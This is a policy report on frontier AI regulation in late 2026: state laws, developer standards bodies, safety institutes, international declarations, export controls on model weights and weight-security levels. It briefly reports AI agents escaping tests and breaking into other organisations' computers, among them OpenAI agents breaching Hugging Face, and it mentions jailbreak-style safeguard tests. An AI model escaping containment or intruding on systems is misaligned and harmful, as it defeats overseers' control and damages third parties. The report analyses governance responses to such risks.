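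According to CSIS, the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws since 2025. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on them that year but dropped it. In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended directing federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. An executive order that December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined further funding restrictions. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

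The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Federal law can override state law, but this generally takes an act of Congress or a regulation based on one, and courts settle disputes about how far the override extends. Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. New York and Illinois have legislated despite the threats. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within weeks of the December order, and Illinois passed its law the following summer.

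The three state laws are so similar that a company can write one safety framework for all of them. The extra burden comes mostly from Illinois's audits, two registrations and the separate incident reports. Supporters of a federal override argue that companies should not have to follow a different rulebook in every state, which is a good argument in general but weaker for frontier safety because the laws overlap so much. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, it would also remove the main American rules that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

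CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that federal lawmakers should learn from the states, which it describes as testing different approaches. The states have shown that laws close to what companies already did can pass, while the strictest bills failed. But three states have nearly the same law, so comparing them will be useful mainly where they differ. It could show, for example, whether Illinois's mandatory audits find problems that California's optional ones miss.

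The administration became more concerned about frontier safety in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before companies released such models. Its June executive order set up only a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their models before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which runs such tests, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and according to CSIS it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

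On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

State law might give the accord some indirect force. In all three states, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. If a large developer falsely claimed to have carried out the accord's controls, a state attorney general might be able to seek a penalty. A company that openly abandoned the accord would not face that penalty. By early October 2026, no federal law on frontier safety or federal override of the three state laws seems to have followed.

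### Standards written by the developers

In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, reports that all three wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body, led by the United States, to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

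They disagreed about how much power the government should have. Amodei wanted a federal agency, modelled on the FAA, that could block the release of a model. The FAA could have blocked the 737 MAX but certified it after leaving much of the checking to Boeing, so a federal AI agency would need its own engineers as well as a veto.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now reportedly plan to set up their own standards body without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, takes this from a report by The Information based on unnamed sources. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed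 to win enough support inside the administration. The reports do not explain how the authority could penalise a member that broke its rules.

The obvious objection is that competitors should not write their own rules. They could agree on tests their models already pass, or on paperwork that only large companies can afford. The public might mistake a certificate from such a body for an independent judgement. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised self-regulation in the week before Stan's article.

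Defenders can reply that the companies have much of the relevant expertise, and that industry already leads the writing of most technical standards. The companies also have a reason to watch each other, since an accident at one could bring strict regulation on all of them. A flawed common test may also be better than three private ones if the alternative is to wait for Congress.

This reply supports letting developers draft standards, but it doesn't show that the standards need no outside approval. The companies based their plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms on the industry's behalf. FINRA is supervised by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves most of its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. Without a similar supervisor, the new authority would lack the part of the FINRA model that best answers the objection.

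State regulators might supply a little of that supervision. All three state laws require developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the new authority's standards would be an obvious candidate. If a large developer adopted them in its published framework, a state could penalise it for breaking them. California's agency must consider existing standards when it sets criteria for designating auditors. It does so after hearing from working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. The agency could reject the authority's criteria for auditors if they were too lenient, but this would not give it a say over the tests that developers choose for their models.

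## AI safety institutes and proposals for an international standards body

Since 2023, several governments have set up AI safety institutes, state bodies whose staff evaluate frontier AI models and study their risks, so that they don't have to rely entirely on tests that developers choose. The institutes have formed a network and run tests together, but none seems to have formally accepted another's evaluation in place of its own. In the autumn of 2026, two groups of governments called for common international standards, but neither the United States nor China joined them.

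### A network with few powers

By August 2024, the UK, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada each had an AI safety institute, and the EU's AI Office did similar work, according to Fort. At a summit in Seoul that May, governments had proposed linking the institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

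Several of these bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). In May 2026, NIST, the standards institute that houses the center, renamed its consortium of outside organisations. The consortium's new aims include promoting American AI technology, though it still has a group working on chemical and biological security.

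The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses in its announcement of an agreement with Canada. The new name suggests a narrower purpose, which may help the network survive, because governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test. But they would also have to decide which results should stop a release, and a network devoted to measurement is less likely to settle that question.

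The network has no authority over its members or over developers. Its members' own powers vary widely, as Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, found when they compared the UK institute with the EU AI Office for an Oxford research group:

| | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Supervises compliance with AI rules | No | Yes |
| Investigates possible breaches | No | Yes |
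| Develops evaluation methods | Yes, for the most advanced abilities | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Models evaluated by March 2025 | 16 | None |

The UK institute had experience testing models but no power to compel developers. It still depends on their cooperation, so a company that dislikes its terms can release a model without its test. The American center also works through voluntary agreements. The AI Office had legal duties but had not yet run a technical evaluation. It has since gained the power to test models and order changes.

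### What the joint tests found

The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, was a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights anyone could download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led it. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its ability to answer from a given text without inventing facts, and its performance in several languages. They reported that small differences in method, and the techniques testers use to run a large model efficiently, could change the results.

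If a multiple-choice test expects the letter B and the model writes out the correct answer in full, one institute's software might accept the answer and another's might mark it wrong. The institutes would then publish different scores for the same model, although it had given them the same answers.

A second exercise, in February 2025, tested two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. Testers used more than 6,000 translated prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. An AI model marked the answers and people checked them. The reliability of the automatic marking also varied.

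This finding limits how far one country can rely on another's test. A British evaluation in English could be correct and still miss a weakness that matters in Kenya. A similar problem arises with packages for radioactive material that are designed to work only in a mild climate, and the rules require every country on the route to approve those designs.

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved on to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The institutes concentrated on how to test agents, because such testing was still new. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, so its score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets and how long each can last.

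The UK institute has also tested models before release jointly with its American, Japanese and Singaporean counterparts, according to Thurnherr and colleagues. One of the models it tested with the American institute was OpenAI's o1. These joint tests show that institutes can cooperate on a developer's confidential model. But each partner takes part in the testing, so they don't show that an institute would accept the results of tests it wasn't involved in.

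### What accepting another institute's evaluation would need

Thurnherr and colleagues propose that the UK institute and the AI Office recognise each other's evaluation results. The idea is one entry in a long table of possible joint activities, and they leave the details to officials. Several conditions would probably have to be met before the two bodies could do this.

Both bodies would have to refer to the same version of a model. A developer might give the UK institute a model in March, train it further and release it under the same name in May. The March result would be weak evidence about the product on sale. A tester can identify a file of weights by computing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. However, the hash doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools that a company adds around the weights, and these affect what a user can get the model to do.

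The accepting body would also need to know what access the testers had. A tester who can only query the public product will learn less than one who can switch off its filters and read its intermediate reasoning. If the first tester finds nothing dangerous, the model may be safe, or the tester may have had too little access to find the danger, and a certificate that recorded only a pass would not show which.

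Agreeing on methods is harder. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a memorandum of understanding between the two bodies, consistent ways of measuring and reporting performance, and regular meetings to interpret results. These steps would deal with many of the small differences that affected the network's pilot. They would not settle how much danger is acceptable, and the brief acknowledges that the UK may want different thresholds from the EU for some risks.

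The UK institute and the EU's AI Office could get round that disagreement by recognising each other's measurements and letting each government judge whether the results are acceptable. The UK institute might report the share of hacking tasks a model completed, and the AI Office would decide whether that share was too high under EU law. The FDA already treats European inspection reports in much the same way.

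Confidentiality is probably the biggest obstacle. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend working together when the information isn't sensitive and separately when it is. They give pre-release evaluations of national security threats as an example of work to keep separate. But these are the results another government would most want, because a test for help with biological weapons matters far more than a test of general knowledge. Thurnherr and colleagues themselves suggest that the UK institute's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could be important to the AI Office and to developers proving compliance with the AI Act.

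An institute could share the score, the model's identity and a general description of the tasks, but withhold the questions and answers. The AI Office would then have to trust the institute without being able to fully check its work. It might be willing to do so if it had examined the institute's staff, methods and handling of conflicts of interest, as the FDA did with European inspectorates. No institute seems to have examined another in this way.

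Developers may also object to sharing findings because the AI Office can fine them, whereas the UK institute can't. A company that volunteers a model for testing in London might become less willing if the findings went straight to a regulator in Brussels. Recognition could therefore reduce the access to models that makes the UK institute's results valuable. Letting developers decide whether to pass on the findings would reduce this danger, but they could then share only the good results.

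There is also a case for deliberately repeating some work. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that the UK institute and the AI Office interpret results separately when the method is uncertain, as it is in much of frontier AI testing at present. For other work, they recommend a clear policy on who evaluates which systems. Under their proposal, the UK institute would concentrate on new methods and the most advanced abilities, while the AI Office would turn established methods into regulatory requirements. Researchers could also rotate between the two offices.

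The existing agreements are more modest. Australia and Canada have agreed to support internationally recognised guidelines on evaluation and to share expertise through their institutes. That could make their tests more alike, but the agreement doesn't oblige either country to accept the other's results.

### Developers' frameworks and ISO's standards

Institutes could start on common standards by combining companies' existing safety frameworks with international standards on risk management. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led memo, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with such standards, mainly ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. The memo also draws on a standard for medical devices.

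Both kinds of document assign responsibility for managing risk, set criteria for judging it, and link assessment results to decisions. A capability threshold in a developer's framework serves roughly the same purpose as what ISO calls a risk criterion. Both also provide for updates and some communication with outsiders.

The frameworks are more specific about frontier AI. They name particular dangers, set capability thresholds and specify when the company must run an evaluation. Most also provide for outside experts, and some for reporting serious incidents. The general ISO standards do not explicitly cover incident reporting, and risk-management standards rarely include third-party tests. Standards also change slowly. IEC can leave a standard unreviewed for up to twelve years, so it could easily outlast several generations of models.

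The developers' frameworks, by contrast, often left out the reasoning that a risk manager would expect. They did not always define risk, explain the choice of thresholds, or show how to estimate the severity and likelihood of harm from evaluation results. Most were also vague about whether the people responsible would have enough staff and money.

Companies are hard to compare without a link between a model's capabilities and its risk. Suppose two models are equally good at explaining how to make a toxin. One company offers its model only to vetted laboratories, while the other publishes the weights. The second model presents a much higher risk because more people can misuse it. Under their own frameworks, both companies could report that their models had crossed the same capability threshold without revealing this difference.

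Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards connect every threshold to the severity and likelihood of harm. They also recommend that companies decide in advance what each result could lead to, such as stronger safeguards, a halt to development or no release. After applying its safeguards, a company should assess the remaining risk and explain how, if at all, it weighed that risk against the expected benefits.

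The list is sensible, but the comparison covers only what the documents contain, and a developer could write an excellent framework and then ignore it. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote or develop standards, which may make them more hopeful about standards than others would be. Still, their finding that the ISO texts are too abstract for frontier AI is a criticism of their own field, so it deserves some weight.

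The comparison also shows that American state laws achieve little by requiring developers to describe their approach to international standards. ISO 31000, for example, does not specify which biological capabilities to test for, so a company could follow it faithfully and someone would still have to add the tests and limits.

### Who should write the standard

Fort argues that the institutes should help write standards because they combine technical knowledge with public authority. Her 2024 paper sets out three possible groups of participants and rates each on responsiveness (the ability to keep up with AI), legitimacy (the trust and endorsement of a wide range of countries and interests) and expertise (the technical knowledge needed to make a standard usable).

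| Who takes part | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds and testing methods |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| The members of the ISO and IEC sub-committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Terminology and technical compatibility |

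The Seoul signatories were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Fort expected such a group to work quickly because its members had similar values. The group could later submit its standards to ISO and IEC for wider adoption. But most of the institutes would need broader mandates and more staff, and other countries, especially China, might reject rules written by a group of mostly rich countries.

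Adding China would make the rules more legitimate and bring in the other leading producer of AI. Fort thought the main barrier was American suspicion of Chinese influence in standards bodies. China might also be reluctant to join a forum full of American allies, so she suggested the American and Chinese institutes could work together without the others if necessary.

When Fort wrote, the ISO and IEC sub-committee already had 39 participating members and 26 observers. Each country has one representative body, usually a general standards organisation with little deep knowledge of AI. An AI safety institute could advise its country's body or have one of its own experts nominated to a working group. This option is the easiest to start but the least likely to keep pace with AI development.

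The ratings are Fort's judgements rather than measurements, but the EU's experience supports her on speed, since its Code of Practice was ready long before the first harmonised standard. The Code's drafters saved time partly by letting each company decide how much risk is acceptable, and a small group of governments might be tempted to do the same.

Fort's options can be combined, and she prefers several tracks to a single forum. The institutes would take part in every track and keep the results consistent. This could work for vocabulary and test methods. Whether it would work for thresholds would depend on how alike the Seoul signatories were, and their later behaviour suggests that Fort overestimated their similarity.

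Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, wants to connect the institute network with the UN's scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers and is backed by a resolution of all 193 member states. The institutes would supply testing experience, and the panel would bring in countries that have no institute. Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, points to ICAO as proof that governments can replace a patchwork of rules with one framework. ICAO is a good example of an expert body with wide membership, although its members can file differences from its standards.

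### The September call and the Paris call

Governments began to consider a new international body after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the joint declaration "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" during the UN General Assembly in New York. It asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

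The declaration also asked governments to coordinate standards and develop shared methods for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. It said that testing models before deployment should be mandatory for companies, and that they should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It did not directly call for a slowdown in development.

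The first signatories were the EU and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign. The UK, France, Japan and South Korea did not sign either, although all four had helped to found the institute network.

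That same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026) in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

Three weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed a body with a narrower role. It would set standards for containing models with advanced hacking abilities and keep a register of serious security incidents, which should eventually become public. The scientists also wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Governments may find it easier to agree on rules for containment than on rules for dangerous knowledge, because an inspector can check whether a test computer is connected to the internet but has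 no comparable way to check whether a model contains dangerous knowledge of chemistry.

The second declaration followed a meeting that President Macron held in Paris and by video on 9 November. This "Paris call" has more detailed commitments, and companies signed it alongside governments. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of them:

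- Governments, developers and researchers will build a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, using the work of the institute network. It will pay particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control.
- The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.
- They will strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, and consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
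- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate their models and have ways to shut them down.
- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm across borders.

The public repository could be especially useful for mutual recognition. If every entry named the model version, the testers' access and the method, a regulator could at least see whether two results were comparable. The repository would be less useful for weapons-related tests, since most of those results would remain secret.

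Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which reproduces the list from the Canadian prime minister's office. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan, but this seems to be a mistake. Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but are not on the list. The EU had no official representative at the meeting, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

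Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not. The American and Chinese governments did not sign either, although the US treasury secretary attended the meeting.

Five of the six governments had already signed the September call, so only France was new. Of Fort's 11 Seoul signatories, only six signed either declaration: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany and Singapore. This is a poor sign for the option that relied on those countries agreeing quickly. However, both declarations remain open for signature, and a government may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to technical standards.

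The Paris call is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would not work without regulators to follow it up. Companies might still keep some of their promises, because many resemble what the EU Code already expects of its signatories.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been holding separate bilateral talks. Senior officials from both countries met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After President Trump met President Xi later that week, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China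 called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

Fort had suggested incident response as a good subject for these two countries, and the new channel fits that suggestion. It requires little trust, since neither side has to open its laboratories or accept the other's tests. But the two governments would still have to agree on what counts as an incident. If each waits until it is certain that an escaped model is dangerous, its warning could come too late.

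### What a body could do without the two leading powers

Some of the proposed work could go ahead without either government. The Paris signatories could agree on test methods, publish results and collect incident reports, with some of the leading American developers taking part. The US center could also contribute through the institute network without its government signing a declaration. The results would not cover Google, Meta or the major Chinese developers unless they chose to cooperate.

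A group of countries could go further by making compliance a condition of selling AI services to their citizens. Developers would have a strong commercial reason to comply if enough large markets adopted the same rule. The EU already has this power over general-purpose models. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has said the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report. However, a sales ban does little about a model that a company is still testing in another country, and a breach can happen at that stage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

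The two powers are most needed for verification. To check a developer's computers, an inspector needs the company's permission or legal authority in the country where it operates. The proposed institution also would not be able to convene governments until someone reported that a model had crossed a threshold. If the model were in California or Beijing and the developer did not report it, the other members might find out only after the model's release or an accident.

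Supporters could reasonably start without the United States and China, because a tested method and a working incident register would be easier for the two countries to adopt later than a proposal on paper. By then, however, both might have their own rules and little interest in changing them. Including their experts in the technical work from the beginning would reduce that risk, even if their governments refused to sign anything.

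## Model weights: rules for moving and protecting them

A developer can send a frontier model's weights abroad as a file, without physical shipment or a customs form. For 22 months, American export regulations restricted sending the most advanced weights to other countries, but the government never enforced the rule and deleted it in November 2026. No international list of controlled goods seems to include weights either. Their protection now depends mostly on the security measures that developers choose, with some requirements from the EU Code of Practice and the American state laws.

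### Four ways to move a model

A developer can copy weights over a network to a data centre in another country, or an employee can carry them across the border on a storage device. The developer can also publish them for anyone to download. Alternatively, it can keep the weights where they are and let people abroad use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send the model questions and receive its answers.

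The US Export Administration Regulations, written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), define an export as sending or taking an item out of the country in any manner. Copying weights to a foreign data centre or physically carrying them abroad is therefore an export. Whether the exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

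An exception covers unclassified technology that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, as long as nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so the exception suits storage better than use.

An export can also happen inside the United States. If a company in California gives a foreign engineer access to controlled technology, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country.

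The regulations do not cover technology that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, so they do not apply to published weights. A developer that posts its weights online for the whole world has therefore not exported them, even though sending them to a single company in Brazil would be an export. The exemption makes sense for scientific papers, because requiring a licence for every publication would severely hamper research, but it is harder to defend for weights that can be used to do some of a scientist's work.

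Remote use of a model is not an export of its weights, because the user receives only the answers. BIS had given similar advice about rented computing power, saying that the provider was not "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). But a customer who rents chips to train a model can download the finished weights, so renting computing power can have much the same result as importing a model.

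### Why a border check would not find them

The time needed to copy a model is easy to estimate:

transfer time = size of the file in bits ÷ speed of the connection in bits per second

The weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) fill a 1.05-terabyte file, or 8.4 trillion bits, if each parameter is stored in one byte.

| Connection speed | Time to copy the weights |
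|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 14 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | About 23 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | Almost 10 days |
| 1 megabit a second | About 97 days |

These are minimum times, because real connections lose some speed to overheads. The times double if each parameter is stored in two bytes and halve if the model is compressed to half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality.

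Data centres commonly have connections of 10 gigabits a second or more, so a developer could copy this model to another continent in under half an hour. Encrypted weights look like any other encrypted traffic, so a government that wanted to find them would have to inspect or block a large part of the internet. Customs officers would have just as much trouble finding them in luggage, because the file fits on a 2-terabyte drive the size of a matchbox, and thousands of travellers carry such drives for ordinary reasons.

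The theft of model weights may also be harder to notice than the theft of a drum of acid, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place.

Checks therefore have to happen at the data centre, before the file leaves. The slow connections in the table suggest one safeguard, which is to limit how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A developer can do this without cutting off its customers, because a model's answers are mostly text and take up little space. If a thief can get only 1 megabit a second past the limit, the security team has more than three months to notice the theft before it is complete. In May 2025, Anthropic announced such limits as one of its safeguards.

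An export licence requirement gives a law-abiding company a reason to ask who will receive the weights and how the recipient will protect them, but it doesn't prevent theft, because a thief won't apply for a licence.

### The control on closed weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added model weights to the American list of controlled technology under the classification 4E091. The classification covered closed-weight models, whose weights the developer has not published, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning.

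BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide and foreign developers offered similar models. California later used the same figure in SB 53.

The rule required a licence for every destination and then made a large exception for companies based in the United States or 18 partners, including Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the UK and several EU countries:

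| Recipient | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Company headquartered in the US or a listed partner, and located anywhere except Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China | No licence, if it meets the security conditions |
| Company headquartered elsewhere but located in a listed partner | Licence needed, normally granted |
| Anyone else | Licence needed, normally refused |

(An earlier passage in the same rule says that BIS would start from a presumption of denial for every application, which does not match the second row.)

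To use the exception, the exporter had to ensure that the recipient had taken specified security measures against diversion. Companies had until January 2026 to comply with these measures, eight months longer than for the rest of the rule. BIS was strict because a single leak could be permanent. A terrorist organisation that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep all the model's abilities and pass on copies.

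The control also applied to models trained abroad. If a French developer trained a model in France on advanced chips covered by American export rules, it would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a Brazilian company. BIS argued that the danger was the same wherever the training took place. But the rule exempted employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed partner from the deemed-export requirement, so a laboratory in San Francisco could let a Chinese engineer work with its weights without a licence.

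Published weights were exempt, as were published models modified with a relatively small amount of extra training. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being.

A further exemption covered closed models weaker than the best published one, since nobody needs to steal a model that is worse than a free one. The control's threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. Suppose a developer published a model as capable as one that takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would then have been exempt. The exemption is logical, but it meant a developer in China could have loosened an American export control by publishing a good enough model.

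### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, although many people had taken the announcement as the end of the control. It also found that a blanket refusal to enforce a regulation was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.

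Commerce took enforcement discretion much further than PHMSA does in its notices about dangerous goods, which still leave companies with rules to follow. Commerce suspended all the obligations in its own regulation and did not replace the control on weights.

Exporters could not be sure the promise would hold, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export-control statute and a later administration might take a different view. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking their transactions against the unenforced rule, although it thought they could argue that they had relied on the announcement.

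The administration had meanwhile turned towards selling models abroad. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting American hardware, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS planned to formally rescind the rule by 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026, seven weeks late, and rescinded the old rule, which it described as never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the provisions removed include 4E091. The new rule also removed the extension to models trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

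### What American law controls now

The United States no longer has a licence requirement specifically for model weights. Unpublished weights are presumably still subject to the general export rules, which restrict exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea, to blacklisted companies, and for certain weapons and military uses. A developer in California can therefore probably send the weights of its best closed model to an ordinary company in Brazil without a licence.

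Different requirements apply to the chips in the Brazilian company's data centre. The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies. Holland & Knight also list the United Arab Emirates, which has its own exception for approved companies.

The rule also controls chips for data centres that rent out computing power. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022 and score roughly 15,800 each, would reach it.

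Training a model with 10²⁶ operations on 760 H100s would take about ten years at typical efficiency, so the limit is low for training, but it is high for running a finished model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them can barely hold the 1.05-terabyte model from the earlier example. A Chinese company with stolen weights could rent enough chips to run more than 50 copies before it reached the limit.

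The rule still affects the movement of models indirectly. According to Holland & Knight, its preamble extends the licence requirement to cases where the data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A chip supplier may therefore have to ask what the data centre's customers do with their models, although those customers need no licence to send them.

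It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that the agency had supported a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

American export controls work better if other countries have similar ones, because otherwise a buyer can go to a supplier elsewhere. Since 1996, governments have coordinated many of their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, Japan, India, the UK and most EU countries, but not China.

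The arrangement covers weapons and dual-use items, meaning civilian items that also have military uses. A member proposes a new entry, and technical experts argue over the wording and performance limits. If no member objects, the annual meeting adopts it. Each government then has to put the entry into its own law, since the arrangement is not a treaty. The EU does this by updating an annex to its regulation on dual-use exports, and the United States by amending the list that used to contain 4E091.

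Members try to harmonise which items they control, but each decides on its own licences. There is no mutual recognition, so a French licence does not authorise an export from Japan.

Every member of the Wassenaar Arrangement has a veto, including Russia. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments have complained that Russia blocks new entries on the control list, many of which cover technology they want to keep from the Russian army. Some members have responded by agreeing controls among themselves. In 2023 and 2024, Spain, the UK, France, the United States and others adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking technology. The United States also waived its licence requirement for exports of these items to countries with equivalent controls, which gave other governments a reason to adopt them. The EU added similar items to its common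 list in 2025.

Model weights do not seem to be on the Wassenaar or EU control lists. The American control was a national measure meant to cover foreign models through American chip technology, and the wider rule drew protests from allies and industry, according to Morrison Foerster. Governments that disliked an American licence might accept a control they had helped to write, but they would first have to agree on a threshold. A threshold based on training compute could be made obsolete by developers' progress before every member had adopted it.

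Even a shared control-list entry would leave out open models unless governments changed the Wassenaar Arrangement's basic exemption for technology and software "in the public domain". That exemption, set out in the arrangement's general notes, covers anything people may freely pass on.

### Five levels of protection

If border checks cannot catch stolen weights, the developer has to prevent the theft. Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a common scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It has five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that the protection should probably withstand:

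| Level | Attacker | Typical resources | General class of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | Up to $1,000 and a few days | Basic precautions |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 and a few weeks | Good ordinary company security |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Up to $1 million and several months | Few copies, tightly restricted access, checks on staff |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | Up to $10 million and about a year | Strong isolation, protection built into the hardware |
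| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion and several years | Isolated facilities, vetted suppliers, government help |

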